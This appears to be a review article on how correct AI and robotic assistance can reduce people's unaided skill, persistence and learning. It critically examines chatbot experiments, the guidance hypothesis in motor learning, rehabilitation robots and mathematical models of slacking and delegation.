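# Skill loss caused by AI assistance that works correctly

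## What it means to lose a skill to a tool that works

Skill loss under correct assistance is a decline in what a person can do alone, or is willing to attempt alone, after working with a tool that made no mistakes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems and a chatbot that had the correct solutions. With its help, people solved more problems than a control group working alone. Once the chatbot was removed, those who had mainly asked it for answers scored 11 percentage points lower than they had on a pretest, while the control group's scores stayed level.

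Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have differed from the rest in ways that three easy pretest problems did not detect. Two of the three final problems were also harder than any in the pretest, although the control group faced the same problems and its performance did not fall. The final problems followed immediately, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted beyond that session. How much any study of this kind can show depends on whether the assistant was correct, whether people then worked without it, and how long after its removal the researchers tested them.

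Researchers encountered this problem before chatbots, in automated cockpits, in classrooms and in robots that help stroke patients move their limbs. Much of the work on AI borrows concepts and methods from that research.

### Correct help and automation bias

A correctly functioning assistant performs to specification and gives correct help, so any harm to the user comes from using it, not from its errors. Experimenters can come close to building one. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people puzzles that required putting six objects in order using five logical clues. Each request for help revealed the position of one object, always correctly. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used the board game Othello and gave their chatbot a picture of the board and the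 best next move. Assistants in clinics and offices do make errors, so a decline in skill there can reflect the effects of both correct and incorrect help.

Automation bias, a better-known hazard than skill loss, is the habit of accepting a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring algorithms, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two errors: overlooking a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and following a machine's mistaken instruction. Both errors require a fault in the machine. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise says these errors occur "when decision aids are imperfect".

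An example from surgical training shows the difference between automation bias and skill loss. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, imagine a resident whose software classifies each fracture and recommends a way to fix it before the resident has thought about the case. Accepting a wrong classification is automation bias, and it may harm the patient. But even if the software is right every time for three years, so that every patient gets the proper treatment and there is no incident to report, the resident may finish training unable to classify a fracture alone. More accurate software would cure the automation bias but would not restore the missing skill. It could well make the skill loss worse, since the resident would have even less reason to work through each case.

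In practice, skill loss and over-reliance can feed each other, because a surgeon who cannot read a fracture is poorly equipped to notice when the software misreads it. In *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found that some writers in the medical literature treat over-reliance as the cause of skill loss, while others treat it as the result.

### Why assisted results cannot show a loss

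Psychologists separate performance from learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change in behaviour or knowledge that supports later recall and use in new settings. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and it fluctuates. Learning can occur without any visible change in performance. In a classic 1930 experiment, rats that had wandered a maze for ten days without reward made as many errors as rats that never got any. When the first group found food on the eleventh day, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats fed all along, which showed that they had been learning the maze during the unrewarded days.

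Assistance can produce the reverse, good performance with little learning. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) argue that education research often confuses the two. They cite a meta-analysis of 69 studies on how ChatGPT and similar tools affect student learning. It reported a large gain in "academic performance", which they think probably reflects immediate success at the task. In another study they cite, students gave better feedback on classmates' work with AI help, but the improvement shrank when the help was removed.

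Assisted results don't show whether a person has lost skill, because the assistant can make up for the loss. Suppose someone can solve 70 problems in 100 alone and an assistant solves the other 30. The joint score is 100. If the person's own ability slips to 50, the assistant solves 50 and the joint score is still 100. Only the amount of help has changed, and few workplaces record that. Robots used to train patients' movements can have the same problem. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking* (Kim, Moon and Choi, 2026) describes controllers that push harder whenever the patient's arm strays from its intended path. If the patient stops trying, the robot pushes more and the arm stays near the path, so the small error on the screen looks like success.

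The experiments with correct assistants support this. When Wu and colleagues used people's results in the assisted phase to predict their later unaided results, the predictions were too high for those who had asked for help and too low for those who had not. In the Othello study, people who did better with the chatbot tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 across 97 players). One player, a 69-year-old whom Li and colleagues call P1, began a 68-second conversation with "where?!" and followed it with four messages that each read "now?". P1 finished with 33 of the 64 discs, just enough to win, and then averaged 24 in two games without help, compared with a median of 28.5.

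We can't say that P1 lost a skill, because nobody had measured how P1 played beforehand, apart from a single opening move, and a beginner has little to lose. The assisted players as a group also did no worse afterwards than 100 people who had never had the chatbot. They held a quarter of a disc more per game, a difference well within chance. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the drop from an assisted to an unassisted score "tool-removal cost" and warns that, despite the name, it measures only what the tool contributes at that moment. Adding up a column faster with a calculator than without one doesn't mean a person has become worse at adding. To show harm, a study must compare people's unassisted scores with their own scores from before they had the tool, or with the scores of similar people who practised without it.

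### What can lie behind a poor result without the tool

Even when the comparison is sound, a poor result can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

One kind of skill loss is deskilling, in which a person loses a skill they already had. For example, an experienced endoscopist might find fewer precancerous growths unaided after months of using detection software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in an observational study, which Trattner summarises. Showing deskilling requires a measurement of the person's skill from before the software arrived.

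Failure to acquire means that the person never learned the skill, because the assistant did the part of the work that would have taught it. In the puzzle experiment, no group got worse. Between the first and last phases, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, while people who could easily get help improved by 1.32. The evidence for that difference is weak, since it passed only a lenient statistical test. Wu and colleagues found that the easy-help group ended up as accurate as the others but slower, at about 112 seconds per puzzle against 92. A before-and-after comparison of the easy-help group alone would have shown improvement and missed that it was smaller than the improvement without AI. In medical writing, Natali and colleagues call this outcome "upskilling inhibition", and Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, call it "never-skilling".

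In a single case, it can be hard to tell deskilling from never having learned the skill. Tsim and colleagues relay the story of a second-year resident who struggled to explain the reasoning in their "flawless" AI-written clinical note. The resident may never have learned to reason through such a case, or the ability may have faded since medical school. A supervisor cannot tell which from one conversation. The difference matters because a lapsed skill may come back with practice, while one that was never learned has to be taught.

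Reduced persistence is a change in willingness. Liu and colleagues put a "skip" button beside each fraction problem and told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty and did not affect their pay, so skipping gained them nothing except relief from trying. The researchers scored a skip as a wrong answer, so the 11-point fall in the opening case reflects both ability and willingness. Their figures allow only a rough separation of the two, because people tend to skip problems they expect to get wrong. Among people who had asked for answers, skipping rose by 11 points between pretest and final test, so the share of problems they tried and got wrong did not change. In the control group, skipping rose by 6 points and correct answers by 1, so failed attempts fell by about 7. The answer-seekers gave up more often and missed an improvement that the control group made.

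Finally, losing a tool in the middle of a session is itself disruptive. A driver whose navigation screen goes dark may miss the next turning but find the one after it without trouble. Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving their control group a side panel too, with worked solutions to the pretest problems, and removing it when they removed the chatbot. The AI group as a whole still solved fewer of the final problems, 71 percent against 77 percent for the controls. This makes disruption a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a panel of examples one has already read is easier to do without than a source of answers.

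### Three ways of testing without the tool

A withdrawal test measures unaided performance after a period of assisted work. Vaishya and Vaish propose "AI-off" assessments for surgeons, in which trainees would periodically have to reach a diagnosis and a treatment plan with the software switched off. Such a test is reliable only if the people taking it actually work without the tool. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had used AI to study were more likely to break the rules on the test that followed.

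A retention test is a withdrawal test given after a delay long enough for temporary effects to fade. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1969 experiment in which one group practised ladder climbing with little rest and another with plenty. The tired group climbed fewer rungs during training but had caught up by a later test. An immediate test would have understated what its members had learned. By the same reasoning, an immediate test can overstate the harm from suddenly removing a tool. It can also overstate learning when an answer is still fresh in memory. Retention tests can also show a benefit from AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students who studied with AI scored higher than classmates who studied without it, and they kept part of that advantage a week later.

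A transfer test uses a new version of the task, again without help. For the unaided games, Li and colleagues chose Othello positions that relied on the same ideas as the assisted position, such as avoiding the squares diagonally next to an empty corner, but had a different best opening move, so nobody could do well by remembering what the chatbot had said. The fraction experiment was less strict, since one of its three final problems had already appeared during practice. Trattner asks for both new items and a delay, arguing that a test without them may measure memory for particular answers or an effect that soon wears off.

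### What rehabilitation robots can add

Some of the most precise evidence on correct help comes from machines that move people's limbs. After a stroke or a spinal cord injury, a patient may practise walking in a device such as the Lokomat, a motorised frame that guides the legs through a set pattern of steps on a treadmill. *The effect of asymmetric movement support on muscle activity* explains that therapists can adjust how strongly the device guides the legs. A robot that holds the legs to the prescribed pattern is working as intended, so malfunction would not explain why a patient benefits less than expected.

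Researchers can measure both how much a robot helps and how hard the person works. The robot's assisting force is measured in newtons, and sensors like those that Kim and colleagues fitted at the wrist and forearm record how hard the person pushes. Electrodes on the skin pick up muscle activity, a direct if imperfect sign of effort. In *Effects of bodyweight support and guidance force on muscle activation*, people with stroke walked in the Lokomat at different settings, and their muscles tended to work harder as the machine carried less of their weight and guided them less. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, cite a larger difference: patients with partial spinal cord injuries used 60 percent less energy in a stiffly controlled walking robot than when therapists helped them by hand. No study of chatbots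 measures effort as directly. Wu and colleagues instead relied on the share of time people spent on a puzzle before asking for help.

The purpose of the treatment matters as much as the instruments. An accountant may have software for an entire career, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the ability to work without it is worth preserving. But a stroke patient has to walk to the kitchen without the Lokomat. Because unaided movement is the whole aim of the therapy, the field had to ask early on whether patients can get too much help. Experienced therapists try to give the least assistance that still lets the patient make the movement, a principle that *Human-robot cooperative movement training* describes as "assisting as needed".

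The comparison has limits. Walking is a motor skill, while most AI assistance concerns cognitive work such as diagnosis, writing or programming. These skills may fade differently. Studies of pilots suggest that the ability to control the aircraft by hand survives long disuse better than navigation and recall of procedures. Patients are also trying to regain an ability they lost to injury, whereas a healthy professional who hands over part of the job still has the skill at the start. And a robot pushes without explanation, whereas a chatbot can give reasons, which its user can dispute or ignore. Both fields do share the gap between performance and learning, which Soderstrom and Bjork document for both movements and verbal material. That is a good reason to borrow the robot researchers' testing methods, but their measurements can't be used to estimate how much skill chatbot users will lose.

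## Laboratory experiments on guidance and the learning of movement

The idea that help can improve performance during practice and still harm learning is older than rehabilitation robots. It comes from experiments in which psychologists asked people to make a simple movement, such as pushing a slide to a set position, and then told them how far off they had been. Researchers call this feedback "knowledge of results". In many studies, people improved faster during practice when the feedback was more frequent or more precise, but this did not show that more feedback led to more learning.

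In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed this work and objected that hardly any of it could support that conclusion, because most experimenters had never tested people without the scores. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) recounts that the review found only a few studies that had done so, and that their results were surprising. In two of them, people practised a positioning movement with scores on 10 to 100 percent of their attempts. Those who got a score every time made the smallest errors in practice but the largest on a later day, when nobody got scores.

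The explanation became known as the guidance hypothesis. A score tells the learner how to correct the next attempt, but a learner who always gets one can rely on it and never learn to judge the movement without it. The hypothesis therefore predicts that frequent guidance improves performance while it lasts and lowers it afterwards. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, extended the argument to verbal learning and criticised trainers for assuming that whatever speeds up improvement in training also helps people later.

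### The founding experiments

The early studies were flawed because they gave everyone ten scores in total. A person who got a score after every attempt made only 10 attempts, while a person who got one after every tenth attempt, on average, made 100. The low-feedback groups may have remembered the movement better because they had practised it more.

Schmidt and Shapiro, working for the US Army at the University of California, Los Angeles, repeated the comparison but gave both groups the same amount of practice. They asked students to push a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. Two groups of 16 made 102 attempts each, one with a score after every attempt and the other with a score after every third. The group with fewer scores made somewhat larger errors in practice and improved more slowly. In a test without scores two days later, that group was slightly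 more accurate, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Delaying the scores had a clearer effect. In another experiment, 72 students aimed for a movement time of 1,000 milliseconds and saw all their scores on a graph, either after each attempt or in batches of 5, 10 or 15. During practice, the average deviation from the target time rose with batch size, from 22 milliseconds to 52. Ten minutes after practice, the groups did not differ reliably. After two days, the order had reversed. Students who had seen their scores in batches of 15 were off by about 26 milliseconds, and those who had seen them after each attempt were off by about 51. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures, which contradicts the trend it describes and the conclusions drawn from it.) The effect only just passed the usual threshold for significance.

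The students who had seen every score immediately were about as consistent as the others from one attempt to the next, but their timing was off in one direction. It drifted further during the test, as if they could not tell that they were missing the target. Schmidt and Shapiro suspected that constant scores had kept them from learning to detect their own errors. To test this, they had some learners guess their own time before hearing it. Ten minutes after practice, these learners did no better than people who had never guessed, and the paper's summary reports only "some support" for the idea.

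Carolee Winstein, then a doctoral student in the same laboratory, studied the question using a harder task, moving a lever in a particular pattern. In the experiment she and Schmidt published in 1990, people who got a score on half of their attempts retained the skill better than people who got one every time. The hypothesis predicts both this better retention and the half-score group's poorer performance in practice, which Reid and Bolton Swafford (2020) report in *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Acquisition of Skills in Rats*.

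Reid and Bolton Swafford looked for the same pattern in 26 rats that had to press two levers in the right order. Lights and tones signaled whether the rats had succeeded, either after every attempt, after 67 percent of attempts or never. Once these signals stopped, the 67-percent group was the most accurate. But it had also been more accurate than the every-time group during training, so feedback after every attempt had not helped even while it lasted. The researchers attributed this to the length of the training, which averaged more than 3,600 attempts per rat.

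Physical guidance, such as that from a rehabilitation robot, shapes a movement as the learner makes it, whereas a score comes afterwards. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994), in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, compared the two. People practised moving to a target with either physical guidance or scores, given either at a high frequency or on a schedule that tapered off. The group with frequent physical guidance had the poorest retention. In a transfer test, the two groups with frequent help were the least accurate. Physical guidance that tapered off did not do the same harm, which suggests that the harm depends on how much of the practice is guided.

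### A stepping robot with four settings

If guidance harms learning by removing errors, a robot that adds errors might improve learning. Marchal–Crespo, Schneider and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *Learning a locomotor task* with 22 healthy young adults and MARCOS, a robot that moves the legs in a stepping motion. The robot moved each person's dominant leg, and the person had to move the other leg in alternation with it, at the same height and rhythm.

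Everyone practised in four modes. Under guidance, the robot moved both legs while the person relaxed. With no guidance, it gave way to the person's leg so that they barely felt it. Under error amplification, it pushed the leg further off course, with a force that grew with the error. Under random disturbance, it briefly shoved the knee twice a second with an unpredictable force of up to 100 newtons. Each mode lasted 30 bouts of nine seconds. After each mode, people stepped for 100 seconds without guidance as a test.

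During practice, both tracking error (the average gap between the knee's actual and intended positions) and leg muscle activity (measured with electrodes) were lowest under guidance and highest under error amplification. Random disturbance did not produce larger errors than no guidance, possibly because people tensed their muscles to resist it.

In the tests, the whole group made reliably smaller errors after random disturbance than after guidance (p = 0.022), but the other two modes showed no reliable advantage over guidance. Marchal-Crespo and colleagues then split people by how well they had done in the test after guidance. The weaker half improved after practising with no guidance and after error amplification, while the stronger half did not improve reliably after any mode.

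The paper concludes that training methods which reduce errors limit learning. The design can't support this, because everyone began with guidance. The researchers did this so that people would understand the task, and they used the test after guidance as the baseline for all the others. Nobody had stepped unaided before that test, so the results can't show whether guidance taught people something, taught them nothing or set them back. People had also had more practice before the other tests, including at least 100 seconds of unaided stepping in the baseline test. Because people were passive under guidance, the experiment in effect compared practising with not practising. It is weak evidence about a robot that helps someone who is trying to move.

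The other three modes came in random order, so comparing them with each other is fairer, but the researchers found no significant differences in later error among them. The result for the weaker half is also hard to interpret, because a poor score on a single test is partly bad luck, so people selected for poor scores tend to do better next time whatever happens in between.

The tests also came straight after training, so they are withdrawal tests, not retention tests, as this report uses the terms. People's stepping muscles worked harder after the two modes that disturbed their movement than after the other two, mainly in the first third of the test, and the difference then faded. If people were briefly more alert after being pushed around, they could have scored better without learning more.

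### Learning a new way to walk

In *A reinforcement learning approach to gait training improves retention*, Hasson, Manczurowsky and Yen (2015) asked 32 healthy young adults to learn an unusual treadmill gait, turning the right ankle outward by five degrees just after the foot left the belt. They randomly assigned the participants to separate groups and tested them again the next day.

Half of the participants, the supervised group, watched a demonstration and then saw their actual and target ankle angles on a screen after every stride, so they knew which way to correct. The reinforcement group saw only a phrase, ranging from "Very Close" to "Very Far Away", and had to discover which movement brought them closer. Both groups also watched a sum of pretend money grow faster as their errors shrank. The groups therefore differed in whether people knew what to do and which way they had gone wrong,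 not in whether they were rewarded.

The groups did about equally well during ten minutes of practice and in a test without feedback immediately afterwards. Overnight, the supervised group's average error rose 120 percent, from 2.35 to 5.17 degrees, while the reinforcement group's rose 32 percent, from 2.54 to 3.35. The groups did not differ when people tried the new gait on ordinary floor, on the same day or the next.

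The evidence for the overnight difference is weaker than these percentages suggest. Hasson and colleagues report the difference as significant (p = 0.04), but the test statistic printed beside it, t = 1.2 with 29 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.24, and the reported effect size agrees with the t. Unless both are misprints, a gap this large could easily arise by chance. The supervised group also did no better during practice, so only half of the pattern the guidance hypothesis predicts appeared.

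### When guidance helps

Some learners seem to need more help. Marchal–Crespo and colleagues cite an experiment with a pinball-like game and a study of reaching movements after stroke. In both, the less skilled or more impaired participants gained more from guidance, while the others gained more from having their errors amplified.

The difficulty of the task may also matter. *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* reports an experiment in which 27 people practised a complex movement for two days. Some received feedback on the timing of their force on every attempt, some on half of their attempts and some not at all. On the third day, all were tested without feedback. Those who had received it on every attempt did better than those who had received none, and the half-feedback group fell in between. The groups were too small to show that constant feedback beats occasional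 feedback, but the results showed no sign of the harm to learning that the guidance hypothesis predicts.

The best amount of feedback can vary even within one movement. *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing* addresses earlier suggestions that less frequent feedback helps people learn the pattern of a movement but makes them worse at scaling it. Similarly, a pianist might learn the rhythm of a phrase better with fewer corrections but its tempo better with more.

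Challenge point theory, which Guadagnoli and Lee proposed in 2004, offers an explanation for such differences. It holds that people learn most when a task's difficulty suits their level of skill. Someone who can already do the task learns little from another easy repetition because it provides no new information. A beginner may fail in a different way each time and not know what to fix. Guidance makes the task easier, so it can help a beginner but hold back an expert, and the right amount should shrink as a person improves.

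Challenge point theory is sensible but hard to refute. In the stepping experiment, amplified errors seemed to suit the less skilled people, the reverse of the pinball result. Marchal–Crespo and colleagues suggest that these people could detect and correct their errors more easily when the robot enlarged them. The theory can accommodate this result too, since the stepping task was so simple that even weak performers might have benefited from a harder version. But if researchers judge how hard a task was only after seeing who learned from it, the theory can fit almost any result. To test it, they would have to measure skill first, predict who should benefit from guidance and then assign the guidance at random.

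Other research disputes that learners need to make errors. In errorless learning, an instructor arranges early practice so that the learner nearly always succeeds, for example by having a golfer start with very short putts. Wong, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning*, begin from the premise that people learn movements effectively when they experience considerable success. This need not contradict Winstein and colleagues' result for frequent physical guidance. The golfer makes few errors but still produces every stroke, whereas a person whose limb is guided to the target may not have to produce the movement at all. If that difference explains the results, a low error rate in practice does not by itself indicate poor learning.

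### How well the hypothesis has held up

The pooled evidence for the effect of feedback frequency on motor learning is much weaker than its textbook status as a basic principle suggests. In *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found that reducing feedback had no significant effect on performance during practice, soon afterwards or after a delay, and that the effect did not change significantly between those times.

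The pre-registered *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* covers 37 studies from the same field. People who received less feedback did better by 0.06 standard deviations in immediate tests and by 0.21 in delayed ones. The advantage was larger in delayed tests, as the guidance hypothesis predicts, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.47).

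Feedback frequency may still have an effect despite these results, because McKay and colleagues judged the studies to be severely underpowered, meaning that they had too few participants to detect a modest effect reliably. Small studies also tend to exaggerate effects, because a small sample reaches statistical significance only when the measured difference is large, and journals prefer significant results. None of the founding experiments is therefore strong evidence on its own. When McKay, Bacelar and colleagues reanalysed research on several other practice methods, they estimated the average power at 6 percent. A study with that little power is barely more likely to detect a real effect than to produce a false positive when there is none.

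Both meta-analyses concern how often people received feedback, and physical guidance could work differently. *Haptic feedback in violin education as a case study* surveys research on training through touch and force. It calls the findings inconclusive but reports that such training tends to beat unguided practice, including in some retention and transfer tests, with less consistent benefits for simple tasks and for people who are already skilled. If that is correct, physical guidance does not generally harm learning. But the survey covers a wide range of methods, and learners have far more to do when a vibration signals a mistake than when a machine moves their arm.

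*Haptic Connection to a Partner Enhances Motor Learning Retention in Older Adults* examines a gentler kind of physical help. Older adults used a robotic device to practise following a moving target, either alone or physically linked to a partner. The groups' tracking errors did not differ at any point, including a week later. An analysis of learning curves suggested that the less skilled partners had retained more than people who practised alone. This is weak evidence for the claim in the title, but the partner's help did no visible harm.

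Engineers still design around the guidance hypothesis. *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) proposes brief nudges instead of continuous force, on the grounds that learners come to rely on a robot that physically corrects them. Other recent studies have not tested this reliance directly. In *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026), people assembling parts moved more smoothly with full guidance than with partial guidance or none. The study did not test them later without guidance, and the paper says its findings "neither confirm nor refute the guidance hypothesis".

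In *Implementation and Assessment of an Augmented Training Curriculum for Surgical Robotics* (2025), trainees learned to operate a surgical robot with or without forces that steered their hands towards safer areas. The forces improved performance while they were on, but the two groups' learning curves did not differ significantly. All the trainees then performed tasks resembling real surgery without assistance. The paper suggests that the benefit of the earlier help may have carried over to these tasks, the opposite of what the guidance hypothesis would predict. The study did not follow trainees over months or years.

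The clearest recent support for the guidance hypothesis comes from *Skill-Adaptive Ghost Instructors* (2026), in which learners took piano lessons in virtual reality by following a "ghost" teacher. The ghost either gave constant guidance or adjusted the amount to the learner's skill. Learners with the adaptive ghost later played more accurately in pitch and fingering, which the paper presents as clear evidence for the hypothesis. But by one measure these learners also reduced their errors faster during training, so the adaptive lessons may simply have been better, with no trade-off between practice and retention. The study also compared two kinds of guidance with each other, so it does not show whether constant guidance was any worse than practising with no ghost.

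## Mathematical models of falling effort and skill under assistance

Guidance may harm learning because people try less hard when a machine keeps their errors small. In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) calls this "slacking" and defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort. He and his colleagues describe it with an equation simple enough to work through by hand. Other researchers have since written related equations to model the skills of people who use AI.

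### How slacking follows from one equation

Suppose a movement requires a force F on every step, and a person pushes with a force u. If they push too weakly, the movement goes wrong by an error e. On the next step they adjust:

u(next) = f·u + g·e

Here g is the strength of the person's response to error, and f is the share of effort they carry over from one step to the next. Because f is below 1, a person with no error to correct pushes a little less at each step. This may be a sensible way to save energy, because behaviour that follows the equation minimises a weighted sum of error, effort and changes in effort.

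To illustrate with invented numbers, let f = 0.9 and g = 0.4, and measure error as the missing force, F − u. Without help, effort settles when the amount lost on each step equals the amount added, so 0.1u = 0.4(F − u), which gives u = 0.8F. The person's effort stays below F because it would decay if no error remained.

If a robot cuts each error to a quarter of its size, the balance becomes 0.1u = 0.1(F − u), and effort settles at 0.5F. The remaining error is 0.125F, down from 0.2F without the robot, so the movement looks better even though the person is doing less.

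If the robot removes all the error, only the first term of the equation is left. After n steps, effort is f^n times its starting value. With f = 0.9, about 35 percent remains after ten steps, so a person who began at 0.8F pushes with 0.28F.

The equation also predicts a quick recovery. Once the robot is off, the gap between the person's effort and 0.8F halves on every step, and after three steps their effort is back to about 0.74F. Slacking therefore does lasting harm only if the person needed the practice they missed. A withdrawal test would show a large loss on the first step and almost none a few steps later.

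Researchers can test the equation by having a robot hold error near zero while they record the person's force or muscle activity. If effort stays level, the equation is wrong for that task.

### A robot that withdraws its help faster than the person

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer used this equation in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, published in 2007, to work out how a robot should help people who slack. They wanted the robot to keep errors small while using as little force as possible, so they chose the rule that minimises the squared error plus the squared robot force, with a weight λ on the force. Leaving out a term for the size of the impairment, the rule has the same form as the person's own:

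R(next) = f_R·R + g_R·e

R is the robot's force, and f_R is the share of it that the robot keeps from one step to the next. The derivation gives f_R = f/(1 + λK²), where λ is the weight on force and K is the stiffness of the leg. Any positive λ makes f_R smaller than f, so the robot must reduce its force faster than the person reduces effort.

Once the person and the robot in the earlier example have settled, each supplies a force of g·e/(1 − f), using their own values of g and f. If the robot has the same g as the person, 0.4, and keeps 60 percent of its force on each step, the person ends up supplying 0.67F and the robot 0.17F. If the robot keeps 95 percent, the person supplies only 0.31F and the robot 0.62F. A robot that kept all its force would eventually supply all of the force F.

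Emken and colleagues tested the prediction with ten healthy adults on a treadmill. A robot pushed one lower leg upward as the leg swung forward, with a peak force of about 6 percent of body weight, which made people step too high. In earlier work with the same kind of push, the average f had been 0.76. The researchers set λ at 0.1, which gives an f_R of about 0.40.

People first practised against the push for 100 steps without help. They then walked normally for 100 steps to lose what they had learned, and practised again with the robot partly cancelling the push. To measure learning, the researchers switched off all forces without warning. A person who has learned to resist the push then missteps in the opposite direction. This mistake is called an after-effect, and a larger one means the person learned more.

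With the robot's help, people made much smaller errors at first. But its force never faded to zero, partly because the robot kept responding to ordinary variation between steps. The researchers then made it ignore errors within three standard deviations of the person's usual step height, about 4 centimetres either way on average. With this change, its help faded to zero for all ten people, and their after-effects did not differ significantly from those after practice alone.

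Four of the participants also walked with f_R set at 0.90, above the average human value. The robot eventually cancelled 62, 88, 99 and 117 percent of the push, and after-effects were significantly smaller than after practice alone. This is good evidence that a robot can take over a task by withdrawing its help too slowly. It does not show that the change happens exactly where f_R equals f, because the experiment compared only two values of f_R and f varied widely between people (standard deviation 0.21). In the simplified equations, the robot's share grows smoothly as f_R rises. The tests also took place during the session, so they did not measure retention.

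An assist-as-needed controller that satisfies the rule can still permit slacking. In the example, the person pushed with 0.67F when helped by the faster robot, less than the 0.8F they would have managed alone. The controller responds to error, so it gives the same help to someone who cannot push harder and someone who is not trying. Ignoring small errors lets the help fade, but a person can still drift to the edge of the permitted range and get a brief push back, as happened in the experiment. A setting based on healthy people's averages may be too slow for a patient whose effort falls faster. Emken and colleagues point out that their participants adapted within a few steps, whereas rehabilitation takes months and may follow different equations.

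*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) also adjusts a machine's help to protect the user's learning, in tasks such as flying an aircraft. Unlike the 2007 controller, this method does not need an explicit model of how help changes learning.

### From effort to skill

Models of AI use add a variable for the person's skill, which changes more slowly than effort. In the simplest version, people learn quickly when they work alone, learn slowly when AI helps, and lose skill through disuse. Di Santi and Florida simulated 1,000 people under these rules in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026). They set the learning rate at 0.05 per task without AI and 0.00105 with it, a 48-fold difference, and the decay rate between 0.002 and 0.004. Simulated people who always used AI ended up with very little skill.

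The result follows almost directly from the chosen numbers, because anyone who starts out skilled loses skill faster than they learn with AI. Di Santi and Florida did not fit these rates to data and say they are not estimating real skill loss. They wanted to test a set of measures, including the change in unaided performance over time. At the end of the simulation, this change was close to zero even for people who always used AI, presumably because they had little skill left to lose. A researcher who started measuring late could therefore miss the whole decline.

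Experiments can test the assumption that people learn far less with AI, and the higher test scores of students who studied with AI, described earlier, count against it as a general rule. How people use the tool may matter more than how often they use it. When Wu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their puzzle data, improvement depended less on how often people asked for help than on whether they kept reasoning for themselves. A model that tracks only the share of tasks a person delegates leaves out this difference.

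In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) let that share change, but they first consider a person who always delegates the same share p of tasks. Skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), where Δ is the strength of decay relative to learning. If Δ is 2 and the person delegates half of their tasks, skill settles at one third, whatever its starting level.

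They then suppose that people delegate more when the AI performs better than they do, and less when it performs worse. This creates a feedback loop in which delegating lowers skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads to more delegation. The model now has two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. When Δ is 2 and the AI's skill is 0.5, a person who starts with the same skill as the AI ends up with no skill if they initially delegate more than a third of their tasks, and with full skill if they delegate less.

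A better AI lowers this boundary. In the limit of a perfect AI, anyone who delegates at all eventually loses the skill entirely, so in this model correct help puts skill at the greatest risk. This total loss depends partly on the simplifying assumption that people learn nothing from the AI's work. When Huang and Vishnoi relax that assumption, skill in the low-skill outcome stays above zero, but the outcome does not disappear. They also prove that people who delegate eventually perform worse than they would have without AI. The proof relies on the assumption that anyone who practises alone for long enough becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI.

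Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to real people, and their worked example uses made-up data. But they explain how to fit it, by tracking what people delegate and giving them randomly chosen tasks to do alone. The tasks are chosen at random because people may keep the easy ones for themselves. It would count against the model if which side of the estimated boundary a person was on did not predict their later skill, if early reliance made no difference among people who started with equal skill, or if a better AI did not lower the boundary.

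### The claim of a critical threshold

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a stronger claim. They argue that human skill collapses abruptly once AI capability passes about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is expert human performance. Their model has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

H is human skill, D is the share of work people delegate, and K is the AI's capability. In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the work they still do and forget at rate β as they delegate, while ε makes it possible to relearn from zero skill. In the second, γ sets how strongly people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and δ sets how strongly they delegate more when others do.

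The data provide little evidence about the threshold. Park and colleagues estimated β separately for exams, colonoscopy, navigation and flying, each time from a single reported decline. Almost any decay curve with an adjustable rate would fit a single number. For flying, they treated the 38 percent of pilots who failed certain tasks as a 38 percent loss of skill, which is a different quantity.

Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The equation, which has three adjustable parameters, fit the scores closely. But countries differ in many ways besides internet access, and most of the scores date from before chatbots. More importantly, the fit did not test the second equation, which creates the feedback loop. They assumed the strength of social pressure and the range of work AI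 can do.

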